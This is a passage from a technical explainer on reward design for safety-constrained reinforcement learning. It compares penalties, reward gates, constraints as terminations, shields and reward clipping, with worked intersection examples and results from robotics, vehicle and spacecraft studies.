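One penalty cannot distinguish a scrape from a serious crash. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, build a ladder of penalties for robots that must reach a goal while avoiding certain regions. Each grade of harm costs $C_p$ times as much as the one below. If an ordinary step costs 0.1 and $C_p$ is 50, the ladder is:

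| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Step through an undesirable region | 5 |
| Step through a forbidden region, or stopping at a wrong goal | 250 |
| The worst kind of wrong stop | 12,500 |

The multiplier $C_p$ must be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the robot could need. With a multiplier of 50, a route of up to 50 steps that avoids undesirable regions is penalized no more than a single step through one, and the reward for reaching the goal is the same either way. $C_p$ is in effect the number of extra steps the designer will accept to avoid one undesirable step, which is much easier to choose than an abstract weight.

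The ladder is still a weighted sum, and it keeps its order only because no run is long enough for the smaller harms to add up to a larger one. The proofs of Leahy and colleagues also require outcomes to be deterministic. If a shortcut has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden region, its expected penalty is 2.5, and the controller will prefer it to one certain step through an undesirable region, which has a penalty of 5. The ladder then no longer prevents the controller from risking a larger harm to avoid a smaller one, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harms involved.

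The range of penalty sizes is a further difficulty. The largest penalty in this example is 125,000 times the smallest, and Leahy and colleagues found that the penalties made it harder for training to converge. They first trained each policy to reach its goals, then added the penalties. They also report that a smaller multiplier than the theory requires often works.

### Too small, too large or too late

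Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, measured the effects of setting the penalty weight below or above a good value. Their controller manages the engine and battery of a simulated hybrid vehicle for 3,605 steps, and the battery must finish between 54.8% and 55.2% full. The main penalty is the weight multiplied by the distance outside that band at the last step. The table gives the share of runs that met the target over the last fifth of training.

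| Penalty weight | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39.8% |
| 350 | 79.7% |
| 1,000 | 49.2% |

At a weight of 100, the penalty was too weak for the controller to learn the target. Missing the band by one percentage point added only 1 point, plus a fixed penalty of 0.5, compared with about 234 for the whole trip. At 1,000, the penalty destabilised training, because a large penalty that depends on one final moment makes the learning signal noisy. The weight was a ceiling on a penalty that training could adjust, but in most of the runs at 350 the penalty stayed close to the ceiling.

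The sweep used a single random seed, which is weak evidence for an exact optimum. Four seeds trained at 350 ranged from 66.9% to 84.0%, so the results at 100 and 1,000 lie well outside that range. The target is also an operating requirement rather than a harm, although any penalty based on one final check would have the same difficulty.

A penalty is probably too small if safety cost is close to that of a controller trained on performance alone, or if return is high but runs are short and often end in failure, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw in the methods they compared with their own. The designer should then raise the penalty, but can catch the worst cases before training by calculating the rewards for a safe run and a harmful one, as Knox and colleagues did for driving. If raising the weight makes the controller jump from far too many conflicts to far too few, the penalty has the wrong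 form, and the designer should penalize only the excess or use a constraint.

A penalty that is too large tends to produce a controller that does very little. Knox and colleagues describe a car that correctly learns that it doesn't yet drive well enough to risk moving, and so never gets the practice it needs. Milder signs are slow learning, success rates that swing from one update to the next, and safety cost far below the limit with little gain in performance. In theory, an excessive penalty for a harm that is always avoidable leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes that policy harder to find. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The final penalty must still be one the designer can defend, because leaving it at its low starting value would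 let the controller trade safety for performance again.

A penalty comes **too late** when the controller receives it long after the action that made the harm unavoidable, because discounting then shrinks it. Typical signs are a critic that predicts high rewards until just before a failure and a controller that only narrowly avoids crashes. The narrow escapes occur because a penalty on collisions alone gives a near miss the same score as careful driving, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The review describes rewards with a penalty that grows as time to collision falls, so the controller is penalized before it crashes. Rownak and colleagues similarly added a smaller penalty for being outside the battery band during the last part of the trip.

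Massiani and colleagues give the general rule that if one doomed state leads to another, the first should be penalised. Early penalties can do harm if they also fall on states from which the controller could still recover. Like the penalty on speed in the satellite example, they make safe states less attractive, so the penalty for crashing may have to rise.

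## Reward gating: paying for performance only while safety holds

A reward gate multiplies the performance reward by a factor, rather than subtracting a penalty from it. The factor falls to zero, or close to it, when the controller breaks the safety limit. Under a strict gate, plan C gets no reward for the 12 seconds of delay it saves, and would get none for saving 120.

### Hard and soft gates

A hard gate is either open or shut:

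$$r = P \cdot \mathbf{1}[C \le d]$$

The last factor is 1 when the safety cost $C$ is within the limit $d$ and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 5 conflicts an hour and exact conflict counts, plan A earns 4, plan B earns 6 and plan C earns 0. The controller chooses plan B, and the designer has no weight to tune.

The result depends on what the gate checks. If the training program applies it to each hour separately, plan B breaks the limit in two of its ten typical hours and earns its 6 seconds only in the other eight, for an average of 4.8. That is still more than plan A's 4, so an hourly hard gate can give the higher reward to a controller that breaks the limit a fifth of the time. The size of a breach also makes no difference, because the sixth conflict in an hour removes all of that hour's reward and a sixteenth removes nothing more.

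A soft gate falls smoothly, so fewer conflicts earn more even above the limit. One common shape is the sigmoid:

$$r = P \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C - m)/s}}$$

The midpoint $m$ is the safety cost at which the controller receives half the performance reward, and the width $s$ sets how gradually the gate closes. Both settings affect which plan scores highest.

| Gate | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
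|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, limit 5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | B |
| Soft, midpoint 5, width 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Soft, midpoint 6, width 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | B |
| Soft, midpoint 6, width 5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | C |

A soft gate centred on the limit halves the reward of a plan that exactly meets the limit, so the designer has to put the midpoint a little beyond it. If the gate is too wide, plan C keeps 31% of its reward, which is enough to win. With the midpoint at 6, plan B wins for every width below about 4.2, which is a comfortable range. In a weighted sum, no weight made plan B win.

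### What a gate does to the break-even point

*Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) compared a gated and an ungated reward on an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator. The tip of the excavator's arm had to follow a set path through the air as fast as possible without straying from it. The controller was a planner that used a learned model of the machine. Twenty-five times a second, it searched for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the next 1.2 seconds, then carried out the first action.

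The two rewards for a single step were

$$r_{\text{ungated}} = \rho\,\Delta\phi - c^2$$

$$r_{\text{gated}} = \rho\,\Delta\phi\, e^{-c^2/\sigma^2} - c^2$$

The error $c$ is the arm's distance from the path, $\Delta\phi$ is the share of the path covered in the step, and $\rho$ is the reward for progress. The gate is the factor $e^{-c^2/\sigma^2}$, which is 1 on the path and falls to about 0.37 when the error equals $\sigma$.

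The break-even point is the error at which even the fastest possible progress only just makes up for the penalty. The path consists of $M$ points and the arm can advance by at most $K$ of them in one step, so the largest possible $\Delta\phi$ is $K/M$. Setting the ungated reward to zero gives $c^2 = \rho K/M$, so

$$\bar c_{\text{ungated}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho K}{M}}$$

For the gated reward, the same step gives $c^2 = (\rho K/M)\,e^{-c^2/\sigma^2}$, with the error on both sides. Writing $u = c^2/\sigma^2$ and multiplying through by $e^u$ turns this into

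$$u\,e^u = x, \qquad \text{where } x = \frac{\rho K}{M\sigma^2}$$

The *Lambert W function* is defined as the solution of this kind of equation: $W(x)$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by its own exponential. For example, $W(e) = 1$, because $1 \times e^1 = e$. Therefore $u = W(x)$, and

$$\bar c_{\text{gated}} = \sigma\sqrt{W(x)}$$

For large $x$, $W(x)$ grows very slowly, roughly like the logarithm of $x$. Canales and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.05$ and $K = 7$. A six-second path at 25 steps a second has an $M$ of about 150.

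| Reward for progress, $\rho$ | Ungated break-even error | Gated break-even error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.105 |
| 160 | 2.73 | 0.124 |

Making the reward for progress eight times larger nearly triples the largest error that can be worth accepting without the gate, but raises it by only 18% with the gate. The error $c$ combines joint angles with distance, so it is not a length. However, $c^2$ includes twice the squared distance from the path in metres, so the tip of the arm can be at most $c/\sqrt{2}$ metres from the path. At $\rho = 160$, this limit is 1.9 metres without the gate and 9 centimetres with it.

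To test the prediction, Canales and colleagues froze one learned model and ran the real machine with both rewards while varying $\rho$ over two orders of magnitude. Each setting used the same targets, with ten trajectories for each of three random seeds. Both controllers sped up as $\rho$ rose and levelled off at similar speeds. The ungated controller gained speed by allowing more error, and at $\rho = 160$ it cut across the paths, while the gated controller kept to them. For both controllers, the 95th-percentile error followed the break-even formula, which has no parameters fitted to the data.

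The comparison isolates the effect of the gate well because only the reward changed. But it comes from one machine, and the gate protected path accuracy rather than safety itself. The gate was also part of a planner's reward, so no policy had to learn from the gated signal, and learning can stall when a gate is noisy or stays shut. The formula for the break-even point should still apply to a trained policy, since it depends only on the reward.

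The gate also multiplies only the reward for progress, not the error penalty $-c^2$. An arm far from the path therefore gets almost no reward for moving forward, but it can still reduce its penalty by returning to the path.

### Multiplying rewards together

Some designers multiply several rewards, each between 0 and 1, so that a very low score on one of them ruins the total. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, did this for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm that must bring its gripper to a given position and angle. They reward the two aims with

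$$r = e^{-e_{\text{pos}}/\sigma_{\text{pos}}} \cdot e^{-e_{\text{rot}}/\sigma_{\text{rot}}}$$

where $e_{\text{pos}}$ and $e_{\text{rot}}$ are the errors in position and angle. They say that improving one factor while worsening the other cannot raise the product. This is too strong. If one factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the other falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the product rises from 0.40 to 0.54. A product rewards any trade in which the proportional gain is larger than the proportional loss.

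Exponential factors give even weaker protection. Their product, $e^{-(e_{\text{pos}}/\sigma_{\text{pos}} + e_{\text{rot}}/\sigma_{\text{rot}})}$, ranks outcomes at any one step exactly as a weighted sum of the two errors would. The robot's designers shrink the widths $\sigma$ as the errors fall, which changes how much of one error offsets the other but still allows the trade. A product prevents trading only if one factor reaches zero, as it does with a hard gate.

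A benchmark for self-driving cars has factors of that kind. Its planning score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the reward for a planned trajectory by measures of whether the car avoids collisions and stays on the road. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, trained a trajectory planner on this score and then added a gated bonus for progress:

$$r = R + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{all four checks pass}]\;E(2 - E)$$

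$R$ is the original score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $E$ measures progress on the same scale. The four checks cover collisions, road boundaries, time to collision and comfort. With a bonus weight $\lambda$ of 1, the planner scored 88.840. It scored 88.738 after the same amount of extra training without the bonus, and 88.720 with a weight of 2.

A gain of 0.1 points is probably indistinguishable from chance, since the 95% intervals on the difference between other pairs of systems in the same work were at least 0.3 points wide. The gate could also add little because the original score already withheld reward for collisions and leaving the road. The bonus flattens out too, so at the planner's average progress of 0.84, a further 0.01 of progress adds only about 0.003. Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting an explicit penalty for collisions and road departures, but the average of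 these two harms rose slightly in both versions they tested.

### Suppressing performance where several risks are high

A controller with several limits needs a gate that responds to all of them. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, put one into the training update rather than the reward. For each kind of harm $i$, a critic learns $Q_i$, the total future harm to expect after an action. The update then makes an action more or less frequent according to

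$$e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_i}\; Q_R \;-\; \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^2$$

where $Q_R$ is the expected performance reward, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the suppression and each $w_i$ is a weight. The square appears because the method uses $Q_i$ a second time as an estimate of the probability of harm. When the critics predict no harm, the controller learns from performance alone. With $\kappa = 3$ and a total predicted harm of 0.5, performance counts for only 22% of its normal value, and the terms for avoiding harm dominate. Zhou and colleagues considered switching abruptly between the two objectives but chose this smooth version, because abrupt switching makes the updates noisier.

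They built their method on top of *Recovery RL*, in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high, and compared it with Recovery RL alone and with a tuned weighted sum. In a driving benchmark, the results were:

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| With objective suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13 |

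Averaged over three seeds, the method cut collisions by two-thirds compared with Recovery RL, but the task reward also fell by a third, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a small decrease. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. Suppression with $\kappa = 3$ cut collisions from 6.5 to 4.4 and reduced task reward by 5%.

A weaker setting, $\kappa = 1$, cut the robot's collisions further, to 2.9, although it should let performance count for more. But collapses rose from 0.42 to 0.54. Safety therefore does not depend on the gate's strength in a simple way, and a designer has to check each kind of harm separately after changing it.

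### Cutting off future reward

The gates so far withhold reward only while the controller is breaking a limit. *Constraints as terminations*, a method introduced in *CaT* (2024) for walking robots, also removes a share of all later reward. At each step, the training program calculates a termination probability $\delta$ and maximises

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} (1 - \delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

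The product in brackets is the probability that the run has survived up to step $t$. The simulation does not actually stop. If $\delta$ is 0.1 at one step, the program counts that step's reward and all later rewards at 90% of their value.

The probability depends on the worst current violation:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the controller exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest excess seen in training, and $p_i$ is a cap the designer chooses. Dividing $c_i^+$ by $c_i^{\max}$ puts forces, speeds and angles on the same scale. The method needs no extra critics, and *CaT* reports that it requires few code changes and adds no computational overhead.

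At the intersection, this is much stricter than the hourly hard gate. The calculation uses one step per hour, a discount factor of 0.99, a cap of 0.25 and a largest recorded excess of 10 conflicts. Plan A never breaks the limit and has a return of 400. Plan B's hours with 6 and 15 conflicts have termination probabilities of 0.025 and 0.25, which reduce its return from 600 to about 165. Plan C exceeds the limit by 5 conflicts every hour and has a return of about 79. The controller therefore chooses plan A, as it does under a heavy hourly penalty.

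The controller can still trade some safety for performance, because a violation removes only the share $\delta$ of the reward from then on. If a small violation has a $\delta$ of 0.02, it is still worthwhile whenever it raises that reward by more than about 2%. In the lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe limits with a cap below 1 as strong preferences, not guarantees. They ran 5,000 simulated robots and recorded the share of time that two policies broke each limit, one trained with all the limits and the other without the soft ones.

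| Limit | Trained with limits | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joints far from normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The robot breaks the speed limit more often than its other limits because the task almost requires it. At the limit of 0.25 metres per second, it can cover 2.5 metres in a ten-second run, which is the distance to the farthest targets. The figures measure how long the robot exceeds a limit but not by how much.

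Even with a cap of 1, a violation half as large as the biggest on record gives a $\delta$ of only 0.5. The cap therefore removes all later reward after any violation, and so rules out trading as intended, only if the violation measure is all-or-nothing. The lunar robot broke none of its three limits of this type, which cover falls, hard foot impacts and contact by any part other than its feet.

### When a gate makes penalties cheaper

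A gate that shrinks the whole reward also shrinks any penalties inside it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues identified this problem in constraints as terminations. Suppose the reward is $r = r^+ - \lambda\psi$, where $r^+$ is the task reward and $\psi$ is something to discourage, such as power use. After a violation, the learner receives

$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - \lambda(1-\delta)\,\psi$$

so the penalty for using power falls just when the robot breaks a limit. Violations and penalties also tend to occur together. A robot that exceeds its torque limit is usually drawing a lot of power, and at $\delta = 1$ it can draw any amount for free.

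The total value from step $t$ onward shows when this becomes an incentive to break limits:

$$J_t = (1-\delta_t)(r_t + \gamma J_{t+1})$$

If the second bracket is positive, a larger $\delta$ lowers the total, so training still discourages the violation, although less than it would without the penalties. If the bracket is negative, a larger $\delta$ raises the total, and training rewards the violation. The bracket is most likely to be negative early in training, when the controller collects many penalties and little task reward.

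The same fault can reverse the effect of a hard gate. Suppose fixed timing delays each vehicle by 30 seconds, and the designer uses minus the delay as the reward instead of the delay saved. Plan A then scores −26, plan B −24 and plan C −18. Only plan C breaks the limit, so the gate changes its score to 0. That is now the highest score, so the controller chooses plan C.

In the lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues address this problem by making every reward term non-negative. A penalty on $\psi$ becomes a reward of $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, which is 1 when $\psi$ is zero and falls towards 0 as $\psi$ grows, at a rate set by $\mu$. Shrinking such a reward can never help the controller. The argument is sound, but they did not train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison, so the practical size of the problem is unknown. One side effect of the change is that a robot collects these rewards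 by standing still, because it then uses little power and moves smoothly, so the task reward has to be worth clearly more.

With an ordinary reward gate, the designer can instead leave the penalties outside it, as in the excavator's reward. This does not work for terminations, because they remove future penalties along with future rewards.

### Gating the reward and the action

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) uses gates to combine conflicting phases of one task. A simulated spacecraft with two arms has to approach a piece of tumbling debris, press an arm against each side and stop it from rotating. The arms should stay still during the approach but have to move during the capture. A reward that simply adds these two aims rewards the arms for staying still and for moving at the same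 time.

Their gate $g$ is a sigmoid of the distance to the debris, close to 0 far away and close to 1 within reach. The reward for the arms is

$$(1-g)\,w_s\,r_{\text{still}} + g\,w_t\,r_{\text{track}}$$

where $r_{\text{still}}$ rewards keeping the arms still, $r_{\text{track}}$ rewards following the sides of the debris, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are weights. As the spacecraft approaches, the reward moves gradually from one aim to the other. A second gate opens only when both arms press near the centres of their faces, and the controller earns nothing for slowing the rotation until then. It cannot collect that reward by nudging the debris with the tip of an arm.

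Even with the reward gate, the controller can earn its reward for approaching by grabbing the debris and pulling it closer. This takes less effort than flying to the debris, because the spacecraft has a mass of 150 kilograms and the debris may have only 15, but it leaves the debris moving out of control. The researchers therefore multiply the arm commands by $g$ as well, so that the arms cannot reach out when the spacecraft is far from the debris, whatever the policy outputs.

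The researchers trained versions of the controller that each lacked one part, and ran 1,000 trials of each version. A trial succeeded if the debris stayed almost at rest for the final second with both arms still touching it. The speed limit on the spacecraft's body was either two separate constraints, one loose and one tight, or a single constraint that tightened on contact.

| Reward gate | Action gate | Speed constraint | Success | Lost contact |
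|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Separate pair | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Yes | No | Separate pair | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Yes | Separate pair | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| No | No | Separate pair | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Single | 23.8% | 3.5% |
| No | No | Single | 36.9% | 37.3% |

Either gate alone is nearly enough for success, but removing both hurts performance substantially. The reward gate saves more propulsion than the action gate. Without the reward gate, the spacecraft used about 16 times as much propulsion as the full version, compared with about four times as much without the action gate. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do not report safety violations for the reduced versions, so the table shows how the gates affect the mission but not how they affect safety. They also give results for only one trained policy per version, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

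Changing the speed constraint had the largest effect. The researchers attribute this to how the constraints-as-terminations method scales each violation relative to the largest recorded. The spacecraft approaches at about 0.1 metres per second but must stay below 0.01 during capture. If one tight limit applies throughout, the approach sets the largest recorded excess at 0.09. A dangerous drift of 0.01 above the limit during capture is then only 11% of the maximum, so with a cap of 0.25 the termination probability is about 0.03. A separate limit that applies only during contact has its own maximum, and with a cap of 0.5 the same drift has a termination probability of about 0.5.

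This calculation does not exactly match the version they tested, in which the single constraint loosened to 0.08 before contact. The approach would then have exceeded it by only about 0.02, so the dilution should have been milder. The gates also seem to have hurt performance under the single constraint, since success was higher without them. The size of the drop is still a strong reason to give each phase its own constraint.

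### What blocking an action adds

A reward gate acts only during training. It withholds reward for unsafe actions, but the trained controller can still take them. An action gate or action mask stays in place after training. A *shield* also predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces the action if the result looks unsafe.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tests a shield of this kind, called *run-time assurance*. The controllers balance a system such as a pendulum and also decide how long to wait before the next update. Longer waits save communication, so they count as performance. If the shield predicts that the system will tilt too far, it substitutes a standard backup controller and the shortest wait. Each time this happens, the learner also receives a penalty of 100. The table gives the average wait in seconds.

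| System | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Cart with a pole | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 0.281 | 0.222 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 0.302 | 0.310 |

In the three simpler systems, the shield improved performance by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the controller could commit to long waits because the shield would catch its mistakes. But their ablation removed the penalty along with the shield, so part of the benefit may come from the penalty.

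The researchers also replaced the shield with a penalty that training adjusts to enforce the same safety condition. In the three simpler systems, this made waits 21% to 52% shorter, but violations reached 35% on the planar quadrotor even for the best saved version of the controller, while the shielded controllers had none. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the adjustable penalty did just as well as the shield, with waits of about 0.31 seconds and no violations. That system also used a different learning algorithm, and the researchers credit its tendency to stay away from the limit. The shield had no clear advantage there because its mathematical guarantee did not hold for that system.

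A shield can also hide a poor controller. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's waiting time and let the controller learn only the control input, the system stayed safe, but the shield switched to the backup at 80.6% of steps. A designer should therefore record how often the shield intervenes, as well as how often the system breaks its limits.

At the intersection, an action mask can stop crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, but it cannot enforce a limit of 5 conflicts an hour, because no single green light causes the conflict that breaks the limit. A shield would have to predict near misses from the behaviour of individual drivers. To enforce the limit, the designer needs a reward gate, an excess penalty or a constraint on the total number of conflicts.

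## What constraints do to the rewards the learner sees

The comparisons so far used each plan's average reward. A training program has to estimate that average from individual rewards, and gates and penalties both make individual rewards vary more. Training can therefore go very differently under two reward designs that rank the plans identically by average reward.

### Mean and spread

Suppose the performance reward $X$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A hard gate $G$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the size of $X$. The gated reward $GX$ has mean $p\mu$. Since $G^2 = G$, its square has mean $p(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$, and subtracting the square of $p\mu$ gives the variance:

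$$\mathrm{Var}(GX) = p\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\mu^2$$

Suppose a constraint acts as a gate that passes a reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ with probability $p$, and otherwise gives the learner 0. The variance of the rewards the learner sees is then $p\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\mu^2$. The first term is the ordinary variation in the rewards that pass through the gate. The second comes from the gate opening and closing, and it grows with the square of $\mu$. With $p = 0.8$, $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 2$, the learner sees a mean of 8 and a variance of $3.2 + 16 = 19.2$, so the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 4.4. A fifth of the rewards are now 0, and the rest cluster around 10.

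A rare, heavy penalty has a much larger effect. A penalty of 1,000 in 1% of steps lowers the mean of the same base reward to $10 - 10 = 0$ and raises its variance to $4 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1000^2 = 9{,}904$.

| Reward | Mean | Standard deviation | Independent steps needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Gate open 80% of the time | 8 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Penalty of 1,000 in 1% of steps | 0 | 99.5 | 9,904 |

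This variation disturbs training less if the controller's inputs include the number of conflicts so far in the hour, because a critic can then predict that the gate is about to close. Only the unpredictable part of the variation still disturbs training.

### The three plans with random conflict counts

At a real intersection, the number of conflicts varies from hour to hour even under a fixed plan. A simple model for these counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If plans A, B and C have Poisson counts with means of 2, 5 and 10, and a hard gate checks each hour against the limit of 5, the gate is open in 98.3% of hours under plan A, 61.6% under plan B and 6.7% under plan C. Multiplying these by the 4, 6 and 12 seconds saved gives expected rewards of 3.93, 3.70 and 0.81.

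Noise has changed the choice from B to A, although B still meets the limit on average. If the designer meant the limit to apply to every hour, A is the right choice, because B breaks the limit in 38% of hours. If the limit was meant for the average, the gate is now too strict.

| Gate on the hourly count | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, limit 5 | 3.93 | 3.70 | 0.81 | A |
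| Soft, midpoint 5, width 0.5 | 3.81 | 3.14 | 0.66 | A |
| Soft, midpoint 6, width 0.5 | 3.93 | 4.07 | 1.28 | B |
| Hard, limit 6 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 1.56 | B |
| Hard, limit 10 | 4.00 | 5.92 | 7.00 | C |

Softening the gate without moving it doesn't make plan B the best choice again, but adding a margin does. Plan B has the highest expected reward with a hard gate at any whole number from 6 to 9. This margin loosens the limit, whereas the usual advice is to train on a limit slightly tighter than the real one. That advice suits a constraint on an average, where the danger is underestimating that average. A gate on a noisy count already penalizes a plan that is exactly at the limit, and tightening the gate to 4 would cut B's expected reward to 2.64.

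Checking the total over a longer period separates the plans more clearly, but it also needs a margin. Over ten hours, B's total exceeds 50 almost half the time, so a gate at 50 would leave B with a reward of only about 3.2. A gate at 60 gives B about 5.6, A 4.0 and C practically nothing. However, checking over a longer period lets a quiet hour offset a dangerous one.

What the soft gate does offer is partial credit for hours just over the limit, which gives training a direction to follow.

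### From rewards to policy updates

The critic is usually the first part of the training program to degrade. It learns by reducing its squared error, and in the penalty example ordinary variation in performance makes up only 0.04% of the total variance. If the critic cannot predict violations, they therefore drive nearly all of its learning.

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) isolated the effect of rare, large targets on learning. They trained a small network to output whole numbers up to 1,023, but made every thousandth target 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a step size small enough to keep the large targets from disrupting training, but at that step size the network hardly improved on the ordinary targets. Much the same problem arises in training a critic when rare, large penalties interrupt small performance rewards.

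The critic's errors pass into the advantages, which many programs then normalise by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. In a large batch with the 1,000-point penalty, a step that earns 2 points more than usual gains only 0.02 in advantage, compared with 1 if there were no penalty. But a batch of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no violations, and then the same step gains 1. The influence of performance on the policy can therefore change about fiftyfold between small batches by chance. Each advantage scales the policy update for its action, so noisy advantages make the updates noisy. This fits the result for the hybrid-vehicle controller, which trained worse when its penalty was too large.

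In small groups, normalisation can even reverse the designer's preference. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method common in language-model training, has no critic. It makes several attempts at the same task and computes each advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If one attempt in a group of eight incurs a huge penalty, its advantage is about −2.6. Making the penalty a thousand times larger leaves the advantage at about −2.6, because the larger penalty also increases the standard deviation used to normalize the rewards.

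Suppose a careful action earns 10, while a shortcut earns 15 but incurs a 1,000-point penalty 1% of the time. The shortcut averages only 5, so the careful action is better. Training samples groups with four attempts at each action, and computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. About 96% of groups contain no penalty, and in these every shortcut has an advantage of +1 and every careful action −1. In the few groups with one penalty, the shortcuts' advantages average about −0.4. Across all groups, the shortcut's advantage averages about +0.95, so training makes it more common. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would correctly favor the careful action on average, but it leaves the full noise from the penalty in the updates.

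### Learning behind a closed gate

A gate that stays shut causes a different failure. If every attempt in a group earns 0, every advantage is 0, so the update gives the learner no information about how to open the gate. If the gate opens on 5% of attempts, the probability that a group of eight contains no rewarded attempt is $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

For rewards that are simply pass or fail, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the share of groups without any signal as

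$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $G$ is now the group size. The first term covers groups in which every attempt succeeds. A gated performance reward does better there, since attempts that all pass the gate can still differ in performance.

The failure is common in pass-or-fail training on mathematics problems. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), which used groups of eight, 58.8% of 16,882 training steps gave groups with no differences in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. Some of those groups were presumably all correct, which is less of a problem. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a share of 85% at the worst point of its training.

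*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that performs badly will fail more problems whatever the cause.

If a learner receives reward only when it meets every limit, adding limits quickly makes reward rare. A robot that meets each of 60 independent limits 95% of the time meets all of them at once in only 4.6% of steps. The walking robot in *CaT* had more than 60 constraint terms. On flat ground, a version with only hard constraints and another that cut off all future reward at any violation earned 0 reward. With graded terminations, the robot earned 682.9 and exceeded a torque limit only 0.5% of the time.

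Heavy penalties reduce exploration even though they don't forbid any actions. Suppose a controller tries an action 20 times, and each try earns 10 points but has a 1% chance of a 1,000-point penalty. The action's true value is 0. The controller has an 82% chance of seeing no violation and estimating the value at 10. If it sees one violation, it estimates −40. A controller that overestimates the value keeps trying the action and eventually corrects the error, but one that underestimates it tends to stop trying, so the error can last. The controller may therefore give up useful actions that are well within the limit.

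### How clipping undoes a penalty

To prevent very large updates, designers often clip the reward, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the lower limit is −100, a step that earns 10 and incurs the 1,000-point penalty counts as −100 instead of −990. The violation now earns only 110 less than an ordinary step, and the average reward rises from 0 to 8.9.

This clipping changes what the controller learns. Without it, the shortcut that earns 15 is worth taking only if it causes a violation less than 0.5% of the time, but clipping raises that threshold to 4.3%. Two violations in one step also bring no larger penalty than one. The designer's code still contains a penalty of 1,000, so someone reading the reward formula would not notice the change without checking the clipped values.

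The best-known case comes from Atari games, where an influential early system clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work across games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth up to 1,600 then both counted as 1, and the trained player had no preference for ghosts. When van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping and scaled the critic's targets instead, the player learned to hunt ghosts. Clipping helped in some games, such as Time Pilot, where it led to a safer style of play that scored more in the long run.

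Clipping can also be harmless, as it probably is in a recent traffic-signal controller. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, rewards the controller with

$$r = 0.3N - 0.3Q - 0.3\,\frac{W}{10}$$

and clips the result to between −100 and 100. Here $N$ is the number of vehicles that get through, $Q$ is the number queuing and $W$ is their accumulated waiting time. The program also divides the two penalties by the number of lanes.

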